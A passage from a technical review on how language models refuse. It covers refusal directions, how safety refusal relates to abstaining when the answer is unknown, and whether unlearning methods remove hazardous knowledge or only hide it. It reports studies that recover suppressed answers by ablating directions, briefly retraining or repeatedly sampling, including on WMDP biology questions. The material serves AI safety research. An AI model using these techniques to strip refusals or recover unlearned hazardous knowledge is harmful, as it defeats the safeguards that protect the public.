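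*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) tracked refusal across the released versions of OLMo. The base model, which had only been pretrained, rarely refused, and removing a direction from it had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the selected harmful prompts and had a working refusal direction. Removing that direction reduced refusals considerably more in the later versions, although the direction itself hardly changed.

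Reblitz-Richardson found similar evidence in OLMo-3. In the base model, the difference between harmful and harmless requests had a cosine of only 0.155 with the final refusal direction, about twice what a matched random comparison would give. The representation of moral content was almost complete by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated it by about 40 degrees, and later training left it there.

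However, refusal does not come entirely from later training. Joad and colleagues cite work by Connor Kissane and others in which base models refused a substantial share of harmful requests, and refusal directions from chat models transferred to them. Late pretraining can also affect how refusal develops. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model that were trained on different data at the end of pretraining. Their refusal rates were similar after supervised fine-tuning but diverged after the same DPO training.

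### The wrapper hypothesis

An older hypothesis would explain why refusal is so easy to remove. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a small transformation, which they called a wrapper, on top of them. If a capability computes f(x), the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is the wrapper. The model then appears to have lost the capability, although f is still there.

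They tested this in small transformers whose abilities they controlled. One model could count how often a particular letter occurred in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the training data, the new letter always occurred a fixed number q more times than the original, so the model could succeed by counting the original letter and adding q, without learning to count the new one. They tested what the model did on strings where that relation failed, and how easily the old ability came back.

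When the training data offered such shortcuts, the researchers often found the wrapper in a few components in the later half of the network. Pruning a small number of weights or neurons could restore the original ability, as could a few steps of training on the original task. Language models trained on simple children's stories recovered abilities in a similar way.

This conclusion depends partly on how they define a capability. They count a model as having one if a linear readout at some layer gives the right output for every relevant input. This is a weak test of whether a capability survives fine-tuning, because the model need not use what the readout finds. The pruning and retraining results are better evidence because the model itself starts performing the old task again. All of this evidence comes from small models and from fine-tuning with low learning rates, so the hypothesis may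 not hold for the long post-training of current assistants.

In several respects, refusal looks like a thin wrapper around the model's other abilities. It develops mostly after pretraining, removing a single direction can eliminate much of it, and general-knowledge scores barely change when it is gone. If refusal is a thin wrapper, removing it should also leave moral judgement intact. This was roughly the case in OLMo-3, but in Llama-3.1-8B accuracy fell by 15 points, so refusal in that model is more than a thin wrapper.

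## Refusing because the answer is unknown: one mechanism or two

A model can judge that a request is harmful without knowing how to carry it out, so a safety refusal needs little stored knowledge of the answer. Refusal is harder to separate from stored knowledge in epistemic abstention, where a model declines because it lacks an answer. The model must then be responding to something related to its own knowledge. If it tries to recall the answer and declines when that fails, the refusal depends directly on recall.

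### A refusal that familiarity switches off

Two studies from 2025 point to a simpler cue, whether the subject of the question is familiar to the model. Ferrando and colleagues, in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features in Google's Gemma 2 that respond to people, films and other named entities the model knows, and that suppress refusals. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, summarise it as a circuit that produces refusals by default unless features for known entities suppress it.

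On this account, the model responds by default that it can't answer. When a question names something familiar, the known-entity features switch that default off and the model answers. An unfamiliar name leaves the default on, so the model declines.

The signal reflects how familiar the entity is, not whether the model knows the fact the user wants. Suppose a model has read a great deal about a novelist but nothing about where she was born. Her familiar name turns off the default refusal, so the model confabulates a birthplace. The reverse mistake should also be possible, with a model refusing a question it could have answered because it didn't recognize the name strongly enough. The Anthropic researchers could induce both refusals and confabulations by intervening on the circuit, which is good evidence that the familiarity signal controls whether the model refuses.

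Refusing because the answer is unknown depends on knowledge only indirectly. The refusal mechanism could respond to whether the model was trained on text about the subject, which usually accompanies knowledge of the answer, and still be separate from the stored fact.

### What appears when abstention is suppressed

Other models answer by default. In Qwen3-1.7B, not knowing the answer isn't enough to cause a refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tested the model on 784 factual questions, 296 about things from before its knowledge cutoff and 488 about later ones. The model refused 147 of the later questions and none of the earlier ones, although it got 156 of the earlier ones wrong. Nearly every later question named a year, so the date seems to have triggered the refusals.

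The author then pushed the activation at the last token of the prompt along a refusal direction, for 30 questions the model had refused, 30 it had answered wrongly and 30 it had answered correctly. The pushes in the table were about as large as the activation, and the table's figures are percentages.

| Original reply | Reply after the edit | Push away from refusal | No push | Push towards refusal |
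|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | still a refusal | 17 | 100 | 100 |
| Refusal | confabulation | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| Confabulation | refusal | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Correct answer | still correct | 93 | 100 | 57 |

When the edit suppressed abstention, 23 of the 30 refusals became confabulations and at most two became correct answers. Most correct answers to other questions stayed correct, so the result is a one-way dissociation between abstention and knowledge. It looks quite different from switching off a safety refusal, after which the model often gives the answer it had been withholding. The test was unlikely to reveal withheld answers, though, because all the refused questions were about events after the training cutoff.

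Pushing the activations towards refusal mainly changed how the reply began. Almost every wrong answer now opened with a phrase typical of refusals, but only 30% of them went on to refuse. Writing such an opening into the reply, without editing any activations, produced about the same share of refusals. The direction therefore seems to control the first words, and the rest of the reply depends on how the model can continue from them. In Gemma 2 2B, moderate pushes away from refusal left 26 to 30 of the 30 refusals in place.

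### Two studies with opposite answers

If safety refusal and abstention share a mechanism, a direction computed from one should resemble a direction computed from the other. In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan compared the two directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.049 and never exceeded 0.183. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so these were only slightly more alike than random ones.

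Aaliyan then removed the safety direction, the kind that *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* introduced. Safety refusals fell from 98% to 16%, but abstention did not change by a statistically significant amount (82% to 88%). A floor effect cannot explain why abstention didn't fall, because it started at 82%.

The opposite test, removing the abstention direction, had only a weak effect, even though a probe distinguished the two kinds of prompt perfectly on new examples. Abstention may depend on several directions, or the probe may have detected a property of the questions that the model does not use when declining. Either way, the study provides only half of a double dissociation.

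Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found nearly the reverse. They built 213 sets of four prompts that shared a topic and a sentence pattern. This is one of their examples, in which each prompt asks how to find a phone number:

| | The model should refuse | The model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | a character in a novel | the Library of Congress |
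| **Safety** | a named neighbour | the building's management office |

The researchers studied Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, and a copy of each that they had trained further, first to abstain and then to refuse unsafe requests. In each model, they computed one refusal direction for abstaining and another for refusing unsafe requests. The two directions were most alike at a layer a quarter to halfway through the network, where their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79.

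Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a shared part of length 0.92–0.95 and a type-specific remainder of 0.32–0.39. These figures look like further evidence, but they follow from the cosine. For two vectors of length one with cosine c, the part of each along the line midway between them is

shared part = √((1 + c)/2), remainder = √((1 − c)/2)

and a cosine of 0.70 gives 0.92 and 0.39.

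A probe trained to tell refused from answered safety prompts was right on 80–86% of the knowledge prompts, about as often as on new safety prompts (82–86%). A probe trained on the knowledge prompts was right on 95–96% of new knowledge prompts, but on only 58–63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers think safety refusal relies more heavily than knowledge refusal on the part the two share. The knowledge probe may instead have learned an easier cue, such as a made-up name, that the safety prompts lack.

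The two types of refusal separated mostly in the last layers. Under the logit lens, the shared direction in the retrained Llama favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the direction separating the types had "presently" at one end and "illegal" and "privacy" at the other. Son and colleagues conclude that the model first selects refusal and then the reason for it. Activations tend to grow through the network, and the study did not adjust for their size, so this growth may account for some of the late separation.

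Son and colleagues added each direction to prompts that the retrained models would normally answer. Both directions made the models refuse both kinds of prompt more often, strongly in Llama, moderately in Qwen and only a little in Gemma. In one example they give, adding the type-specific remainder also changed the model's stated reason for refusing. But adding almost any refusal-related direction can make a model refuse, so these results are weak evidence that ordinary abstention depends on the shared part. Unlike Aaliyan, they did not test this directly by removing the safety direction and checking whether abstention fell.

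### Where the disagreement could come from

The choice of model can't explain the disagreement, because both studies tested Gemma-2-9B, for which Aaliyan reported a cosine of 0.123 and Son and colleagues reported 0.711. The choice of layer also explains little of it. Son and colleagues picked the layer with the highest cosine, while Aaliyan averaged over all layers, but even the highest value Aaliyan found in Llama was far below the lowest of Son and colleagues' six peak values.

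Carefully matching prompts does not by itself produce strong alignment between the knowledge and safety directions. A direction also picks up differences of subject and style between prompts, which Itai and colleagues limited in Qwen3-4B by building pairs that differed only in the phrase that should cause the refusal. For knowledge, they replaced a real name in a trivia question with a fictional one, and for safety, they replaced a harmful action with a harmless one. Directions from these pairs changed the model's behaviour more than directions from unmatched prompts did, but the cosine between the knowledge and safety directions was only 0.19.

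Son and colleagues went further and matched the two types to each other. This removes differences of topic, but it may also have put something other than refusal into both directions. They had a language model write the answerable prompts, with instructions that favoured public institutions for both types. As a result, the refused prompt often had an obscure or private target, while its answerable partner had a public one. Averaging would keep that difference in both directions and make them more alike. The researchers checked that sharing a sentence pattern had not made the refused prompts unusually similar, but this does not address the difference in targets.

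The two studies may also differ in what they count as abstention. All 20 of Son and colleagues' topics were suited to safety refusals, including stalking, forged documents and malware. The knowledge prompts asked about made-up or unverifiable targets within the same topics, so a model might decline them partly because they sound dangerous. Human reviewers agreed that the intended reasons for refusal were clear, but this doesn't show why the models refused. If many of the knowledge refusals were partly safety refusals, a high cosine would be unsurprising.

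These problems make Son and colleagues' cosine a poor estimate of how much ordinary abstention has in common with safety refusal, but they do not show that the two are unrelated. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the safety direction from Qwen3-4B's activations, abstention on questions about fictional entities also fell. One question asked who played a character who doesn't exist. Before the edit, the model wrote in its reasoning that it did not recall the character and gave no name, but after the edit it invented an actress.

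Aaliyan found no such drop, possibly because the edits differed. Projecting out a direction reduces the activation's component along it to zero, while subtracting a fixed vector can push that component far past zero. Itai and colleagues subtracted 16 units. At a cosine of 0.19 with the knowledge direction, that also moves the activation about 3 units against it, and their matched directions had noticeable effects even at small strengths. A modest overlap could therefore produce the side effect without a common refusal mechanism. The effects were also uneven, since subtracting a direction for ambiguous questions lowered abstention on fictional entities but barely affected refusals of harmful requests.

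Aaliyan's ablation is the strongest single result here because it is hard to reconcile with a shared step that both kinds of refusal must pass through. At least in Llama-3.1-8B, the safety direction does not seem necessary for abstention. There is also fairly good evidence for some overlap, including training runs by Son and colleagues, which do not rely on comparing directions. They trained each model on safety examples alone, using data meant to discourage needless refusals, and then gave it trivia questions. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

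| Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −14.6 | −0.6 | +15.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −5.8 | −9.7 | +15.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −22.7 | −7.0 | +29.7 |

All three models refused far more trivia questions. In Llama, nearly all of the additional refusals replaced correct answers, so the training made the model refuse more without making it better at recognizing what it did not know. Llama also lost 6 points on MMLU and Gemma lost 15, which suggests the training did some general damage, but Qwen lost only 1.5 points and still refused more.

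The reverse effect was less consistent. Training the models to say "I don't know", as some unlearning methods do, raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound unsafe from 26% to 60% in Llama and from 35% to 55% in Qwen. In Gemma, the rate fell from 83% to 69%.

### Detecting an unanswerable question and acting on it

A model's activations can show whether a question is answerable even when its replies do not. SelfAware is a set of 3,369 questions, about a third of them unanswerable because, for example, they are subjective or about the future. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe at layer 15 separates the two kinds with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind). The model abstains on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions, compared with about 27% of the answerable ones, so whether it abstains has little to do with whether the question is answerable. Some of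 its abstentions on answerable questions may be sensible, since it may not know the answer.

The probe may be detecting the question's wording and not the model's assessment of the question, so the result does not establish that the model represents the question as unanswerable and answers anyway. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) shows how much the wording reveals by comparing SelfAware with CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false premise. CREPE's two kinds of question come from the same source, so their wording differs much less. Each score below is the probability that a method correctly ranks a random pair of questions, one of each kind (0.5 is guessing). The ranges cover five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

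| What the classifier sees | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Only the words of the question | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| The model's confidence in its answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| The model's activations | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

Much of the near-perfect score on SelfAware comes from how its questions are worded, although the activations still contain information that the wording does not. A probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.65–0.70 on CREPE, which suggests that a moderate part of the signal is not specific to SelfAware.

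An unanswerable question is also different from a question whose answer the model lacks. Wagner divided the SelfAware questions into those the model answered correctly, those it could have answered but got wrong, and those with no answer. In Gemma 2 2B the average scores, in standardised units, were:

| Questions | Answerability according to the probe | Confidence in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 0.90 | 0.77 |
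| Answerable but answered wrongly | 0.86 | −0.23 |
| Unanswerable | −0.90 | −0.05 |

The answerability probe barely distinguishes questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. The labels alone don't explain this, because a probe trained without any wrongly answered questions still grouped them with the correctly answered ones. An answerability probe is therefore mostly detecting a kind of question, and its accuracy is weak evidence about whether the model can detect gaps in its own stored knowledge.

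Activations reveal such gaps more clearly in some models than in others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* measured how much better a probe of the activations predicts whether an answer will be correct than the question's text does. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the gain was 25 percentage points in Llama 3.2 3B but only 4 in Qwen3-1.7B and 6 in Qwen3-4B, so size does not seem to be the reason. The author thinks the most plausible explanation is a stage of Llama 3's post-training that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly.

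Wagner also tested whether a model could act on the information in its activations. Llama-3.1-8B received 120 CREPE questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones. With an ordinary prompt, it explicitly challenged none of the false premises. The table gives the percentage of premises it challenged under other conditions.

| Which questions came with an instruction to point out false assumptions | False premises challenged | Sound premises challenged |
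|---|---|---|
| All | 74 | 57 |
| 35%, chosen at random | 26 | 20 |
| 35%, chosen by the probe | 42 | 14 |

The instruction made the model more willing to object but did little to help it identify which questions it should object to. Using the probe to choose those questions improved the selection, so the activations held useful information that the model was not using well. There is therefore a gap between detecting a problem and acting on it, but it is smaller than the difference between 97.4% and 24.4%.

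### Measuring whether refusals follow ignorance

A model's refusal rate cannot show whether it refuses the right questions, because a developer can raise the rate just by asking for more caution. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, proposed a measure called the Refusal Index:

Refusal Index = correlation between rank(rᵢ) and rank(wᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the probability that the model refuses question i, and wᵢ is the probability that it would get the question wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

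Estimating these probabilities directly would take many samples per question, so Pan and colleagues run the test twice. In the first pass the model may refuse. In the second, it has to answer the questions it refused. They then assume that each refusal and each error occurs when a hidden, normally distributed score passes a threshold, find the correlation ρ between the two scores that best fits the counts, and convert it with

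Refusal Index = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2)

For example, suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 questions and would get 50 of the 100 wrong if it answered them all. If its refusals were random, it would get about 25 of the refused questions wrong. If it would get 35 of them wrong, ρ is 0.59 and the index is 0.57.

The researchers tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025. For five of them, they varied how cautious the prompt asked the model to be. The refusal rate varied between prompts by 39% of its average, while the index varied by only 9%. The index was less stable for Gemma-3-12B, varying by 23%. Across models, accuracy explained only about a quarter of the differences in the index, which was more closely related to the model's developer than to its size.

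This stability suggests an analogy with signal detection theory, which measures response bias separately from sensitivity. A cautious prompt makes the model more willing to refuse without much improving its ability to pick out the questions it would get wrong. Willingness to refuse and sensitivity to ignorance therefore seem at least partly separable in behaviour, but the index does not show whether they have separate mechanisms.

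A positive index also does not show that a model's refusals depend on its stored knowledge. Qwen3-1.7B refused only questions about events after its cutoff. It answered 19% of all post-cutoff questions correctly, compared with 47% of questions about earlier events. Its index on that set would probably be above zero even if the date in the question had triggered every refusal.

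## Whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it

Most of the experiments so far changed a model's refusals and then checked its knowledge. Unlearning tries to remove some knowledge and leave the rest of the model unchanged, so it could supply the missing half of the double dissociation. This works only if the knowledge is gone, because a model that has only learned to avoid a subject has something closer to a new kind of refusal.

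### What each method rewards

An unlearning method works with a *forget set*, the material it should remove, and a *retain set*, the material it should leave intact. Most methods train the model to lower a loss with two parts:

loss = λ₁ × (forget loss) + λ₂ × (retain loss)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much damage to the rest of the model the developer will accept. The retain loss usually keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to what they were before unlearning. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

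*Gradient ascent* is training run backwards. Normal training lowers ℓ(x) = −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives to a text x, and gradient ascent raises ℓ on the forget set. Because ℓ has no upper limit, making the text even less likely always counts as progress, and long training wrecks the model. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, used it to remove 100 historical facts from Llama-3.2-3B. Afterwards the model could answer none of the forget questions and none of the retain questions either. *Gradient difference* adds a retain loss to limit this:

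loss = −ℓ(forget set) + α ℓ(retain set)

*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) weakens the push as the answer becomes less likely:

forget loss = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log r)

Here r is the probability of the forget-set answer under the new model divided by its probability under the original, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. NPO's gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as r falls, but slowly if β is small. At β = 0.05, the value Łucki and colleagues used, the factor is still 0.89 when an answer has become a hundred times less likely. Their first NPO models collapsed, so they added a retain loss.

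RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, acts on activations instead of words:

loss = average of ‖h(t) − c u‖² on forget text + α × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² on retain text

In this formula, h(t) is the activation for token t at an early layer, h₀(t) is the same activation in the original model, u is a fixed noise vector, and c sets the size of u. The first term falls as the activations on hazardous text all turn into the same meaningless vector. Neither term measures whether later layers still hold the facts. Łucki and colleagues found that the model writes gibberish once it detects a hazardous subject. A safety refusal works in much the same way, since the model first recognises the subject and then blocks the answer.

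Other methods train an explicit refusal. The simplest replaces each answer in the forget set with "I don't know" and then trains normally:

loss = ℓ(retain set) + ℓ(forget questions answered "I don't know")

The true answer appears nowhere in this loss. If the answer is two tokens long, its probability is p(first) × p(second given first). Making "I" the likely first word must lower p(first), but the loss does not depend on p(second given first), which may contain much of the fact. Training might damage the stored fact as a side effect, but that damage would not itself lower the loss.

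In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) taught the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B about fictitious authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. Methods that trained only the final answer left much of the material they were meant to remove in the reasoning the model writes before answering. Even when unlearning seemed to have worked, making the model skip or shorten its reasoning could bring the answers back.

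DPO, the preference method that Łucki and colleagues used for refusal training, does include the true answer, as the reply to avoid:

loss = −(1/β) × average of log σ(β log r_refusal − β log r_answer)

Each r is again a probability under the new model divided by the probability under the original. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it falls whenever the refusal becomes more probable relative to the answer, regardless of what happens to the knowledge behind the answer.

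LUNAR moves a model's activations towards a refusal without specifying any words. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, first average the activations on prompts that the model already declines, then subtract the average on the forget set. The declined prompts are either harmful requests or questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of an invented country, so they contain nothing about the facts to be removed. Training then changes a single weight matrix, usually in one layer, to add this difference r to the activations on the forget set. In the notation of *TULIP* (2026), the loss is

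loss = average of ‖a(x) − a₀(x) − c r‖ on the forget set + average of ‖a(x) − a₀(x)‖ on the retain set

where a₀(x) is the layer's original output, a(x) is its new output, and c is the strength of the shift. A perfect solution adds the same vector to every forget-set activation. Two questions with different answers would then have activations that differ exactly as they did before. So LUNAR's loss is lowest for a model that keeps everything this layer's output contains about the answer and shifts it to a place that leads to a refusal.

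| Method | What lowers the forget loss | Role of the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent and gradient difference | the forget text becomes less likely | penalised |
| NPO | the same, with a push that fades | penalised |
| RMU | activations on forget text approach one fixed vector | part of the input only |
| "I don't know" training | a stock refusal becomes more likely | none |
| Refusal training with DPO | the refusal gains on the true answer | penalised |
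| LUNAR | one layer's output shifts towards that of declined prompts | none |

Penalising the answer does not guarantee that the knowledge is removed either. These losses measure how likely the model is to write the answer after the training prompts, and that likelihood can fall while the knowledge is still stored in the model.

### Unlearning and refusal training with the same score

In 2024, Łucki and colleagues asked whether unlearning does anything that refusal training doesn't. They compared three modified copies of Zephyr-7B: one unlearned with RMU, one unlearned with NPO, and one trained with DPO to refuse questions on hazardous subjects. The original model scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions. The table gives the copies' scores in percent.

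| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| After training on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| With directions removed from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

The normal test could not tell the three apart. If anything, the copy that had only learned to refuse looked the most thoroughly unlearned.

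Reading the intermediate layers did distinguish them, and the refusal-trained copy revealed the most. The paper's text gives its score as 56%, but the results table has 48.2%, and a second table, for questions in the chat format, has 50.7%. The figure 56.1% appears only in the results for removing directions, so the number in the text may have been copied from there by mistake. The three methods rank in the same order with any of these figures.

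The ten training examples came from the retain set, which covers general biology and has no overlap with the hazardous material. After correction for guessing, training on them restored the RMU model to 93% of its original score, the refusal-trained model to 81% and the NPO model to 70%. With 1,000 examples, all three recovered fully. Ten harmless examples cannot teach a model hundreds of facts about dangerous pathogens, so the facts must have still been in the weights.

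RMU appeared to remove knowledge the most completely, because almost none could be read from the model's activations at any layer. But it was also the easiest of the three methods to reverse. RMU adds noise in three early layers, which garbles the activations in later layers but leaves the weights that hold the facts largely unchanged. Failing to find an answer in a model's activations is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge has been removed.

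Removing directions restored the RMU model's full score, even when done in only those three layers. A few directions, the same for every question, could not have supplied the answers to 1,273 questions. With NPO and refusal training, removing the direction at a single layer brought the score to at most 38%, so their changes must be spread more widely through the network.

NPO resisted recovery best, and Łucki and colleagues think it may remove knowledge more deeply. It also lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%, so some of the lost knowledge could be due to general damage to the model. General damage can't be the whole explanation, because refusal training lowered MMLU further, to 49.7%, and was easier to reverse.

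### Why this refusal training lowered a forced-choice score

The refusal-trained copy's 27.9% seems odd at first because forced choice is meant to bypass refusal, as it did in the WMDP experiment with Llama-3.1-8B.

The difference comes from the training data. Łucki and colleagues wrote their training questions in the benchmark's own layout, with four lettered options and a cue for the answer, and trained the copy to avoid replying with the correct letter followed by the correct answer. This lowered the probability of the correct letter at the position where the benchmark measures it. Ordinary safety training mostly uses open-ended requests and doesn't train the model to avoid a letter. The copy's choice of letter lost most of its connection with the correct answer. If the copy had just learned to avoid the correct option, it would have scored below 25%.

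Even this loss depended on formatting. The chat format surrounds a question with markers that show who is speaking. An early copy trained only with those markers scored 28.7% when the test used them and 46.8% when it did not. Another, trained only without them, scored 38.2% with the markers and 26.2% without. Changing the markers does not change the weights, so at least a large part of the drop was suppression rather than removal. Łucki and colleagues therefore used the chat format for half of the final training examples.

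For the NPO and refusal-trained copies, the ten recovery examples were also multiple-choice questions, whereas RMU recovered after training on ordinary text. The ten examples may have worked mainly by getting the model used to answering with a letter again. This doesn't weaken the conclusion that the knowledge was there, because practice at choosing letters doesn't teach the model which letter is right. But the examples might do less for free-text answers.

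### Recovering some facts by retraining on others

Retraining a model on the removed material gives results that are hard to interpret. The model may learn the facts again if it sees many examples, but a test with very few may be too weak to reveal facts it still stores. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a way to avoid this problem.

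They begin with a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the model's weights, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells you about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, and the model had learned that, the weights after successful unlearning should look no different. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

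Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They unlearn a set of independent facts, split the facts at random into two groups, T and V, then retrain the model on T and test it on V. Learning when Pac-Man came out doesn't help a model guess when Juan Carlos became king of Spain, so a correct answer about V has to come from information still in the unlearned weights. Retraining on T can recover that information because the unlearning method suppressed both groups in the same way, and undoing the suppression for one tends to undo it for the other.

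The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. Three of the four datasets covered things the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP without questions that overlap. Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. Their measure is

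recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

For every method, retraining restored at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on pretrained knowledge, in settings where unlearning reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. Both the original and retrained accuracies include lucky guesses, which raises this rate slightly. If the original model scored 80%, for instance, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 70.4% after retraining, or about 83% of the original score once both are corrected for guessing. Stronger unlearning did not help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce retain accuracy to 25%, retraining brought accuracy on the forgotten years back to a high level.

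None of these methods trains the model to refuse, and one trains it to confabulate. A model that produces wrong answers or noise can evidently still have the knowledge, just as a model that refuses can.

Two checks support the method. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. Its accuracy on the people left out of retraining was at most 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so a model can infer little about V from T. They also built a model with knowledge they knew to be hidden. They taught it the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, which left the layers where it had learned them unchanged. Accuracy on the forgotten years dropped from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

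The exception was the birth years of those same invented people. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, their recovery rate was below 35%, which is close to no recovery given the allowance for guessing. RMU's rate was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned by fine-tuning are stored superficially and are easy to overwrite, in line with the wrapper hypothesis. Retraining recovered the information with an earlier version of the dataset that contained a few duplicate names, so small leaks between the two groups may have a large effect on recovery.

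Popular unlearning benchmarks, such as TOFU with its 200 invented authors, train a model on fictitious facts and then test whether a method can remove them. A method that does well on these benchmarks may fail on what a model learned in pretraining, which is where hazardous knowledge comes from.

Failing to recover the facts in V after retraining on other facts would not prove that unlearning had removed them. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts would not uncover the rest.

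### Asking the same question many times

The methods in those 2024 experiments are no longer the newest. Later tests have also moved beyond a single reply per question, since a model that usually withholds an answer may still give it occasionally. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, score the most revealing of k replies:

leak@k = expected value of max(S₁, …, S_k)

Each S is between 0 and 1 and measures how well a reply matches the true answer. The results are for a model with one billion parameters on TOFU, where a reply scores 1 if it implies the true answer and 0 if it doesn't.

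| Model | 1 reply | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on all the authors | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| Unlearned with RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

NPO's rise from 0.206 to 0.745 overstates how much knowledge remained, because a model never trained on these authors also guessed an acceptable answer to most questions within 128 attempts. The excess over that model's score is more informative. With one reply, NPO kept 31% of the original model's excess (0.037 of 0.119), and with 128 it kept 47% (0.123 of 0.264). Repeated sampling therefore reveals knowledge that a single reply misses, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

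Reisizadeh and colleagues also show how the leaks happen. If random sampling selects the first token of the forgotten answer, the model becomes confident about the tokens that follow. We would expect this if training lowered the probability of starting an answer but left the rest of the answer in place.

RULE, their own method, samples replies from the model during training and adds any leaking replies to the forget set. The resulting model scores 0.041, far below the model that never saw the authors. A model that lacked the knowledge would still guess correctly sometimes, so a model that scores this low has learned to avoid the subject, whether or not it still has the knowledge.

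NPO can also lead a model to avoid answering, though its loss doesn't explicitly train refusal. When the researchers added a fifth option to WMDP questions, an apology for not knowing the answer, a copy of Zephyr trained with NPO chose it more than 90% of the time. They take this as a sign of excessive forgetting, but a model that still knew the facts and had learned to avoid the four original options might do the same.

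### LUNAR and its retest

Shen and colleagues tested LUNAR mainly on made-up contracts and on TOFU. Their main score combines F, the overlap between the model's replies and the true answers on the forget set, with R, the same overlap on the retain set:

deviation score = 100 × √(F² + (1 − R)²)

On the contracts, LUNAR scored 7.8 in Llama-2-7B, while a model that had never seen the forgotten contracts scored 34.1 (lower is better). LUNAR can hardly have left less knowledge than a model that never had any, so refusing lowers the score more than not knowing does. This is probably because a model without the knowledge guesses. Asked when a contract took effect, the model that had never seen it made up a date, which can share words with the real one, while the LUNAR model said it could not determine the date.

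The researchers tried to recover the answers by skipping the edited layers, subtracting the added vector, storing the weights at lower precision, and rewording the questions. The overlap between the model's answers and the true answers never rose above 0.17. They think subtraction fails because training only approximates the intended shift, and a small error is enough to prevent the recovery of a precise fact.

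A 2026 retest, which applied LUNAR to one layer of Llama-2-7B and again used the contracts, reached a different conclusion. The model answered about 5% of the questions correctly on a single attempt and about 30% within 16 attempts. As with NPO, that rise proves little without a comparison to a model never trained on the contracts. Further training that rewarded correct replies raised the single-attempt score to 60%, but the reward depended on the true answers, so this training could have taught the model some of them.

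The best evidence in the retest came from removing one direction from the edited layer's output, without retraining. This recovered every answer when the direction was found using the original weights, and 45% of them when it was estimated from the unlearned model alone. One direction shared by all the questions cannot contain dozens of separate dates and names, so the answers must still have been in the model. This is what we would expect from LUNAR's loss, because its ideal solution is a constant shift.

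The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, because Shen and colleagues ran their recovery tests on a version that edits several layers. Spreading the edit across layers may make it harder to undo, but the loss still rewards the same thing.

### Later claims of durable forgetting

The strongest case for a refusal target comes from Singh and colleagues. Their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer forget questions with "No idea", but measures the distance to that target with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

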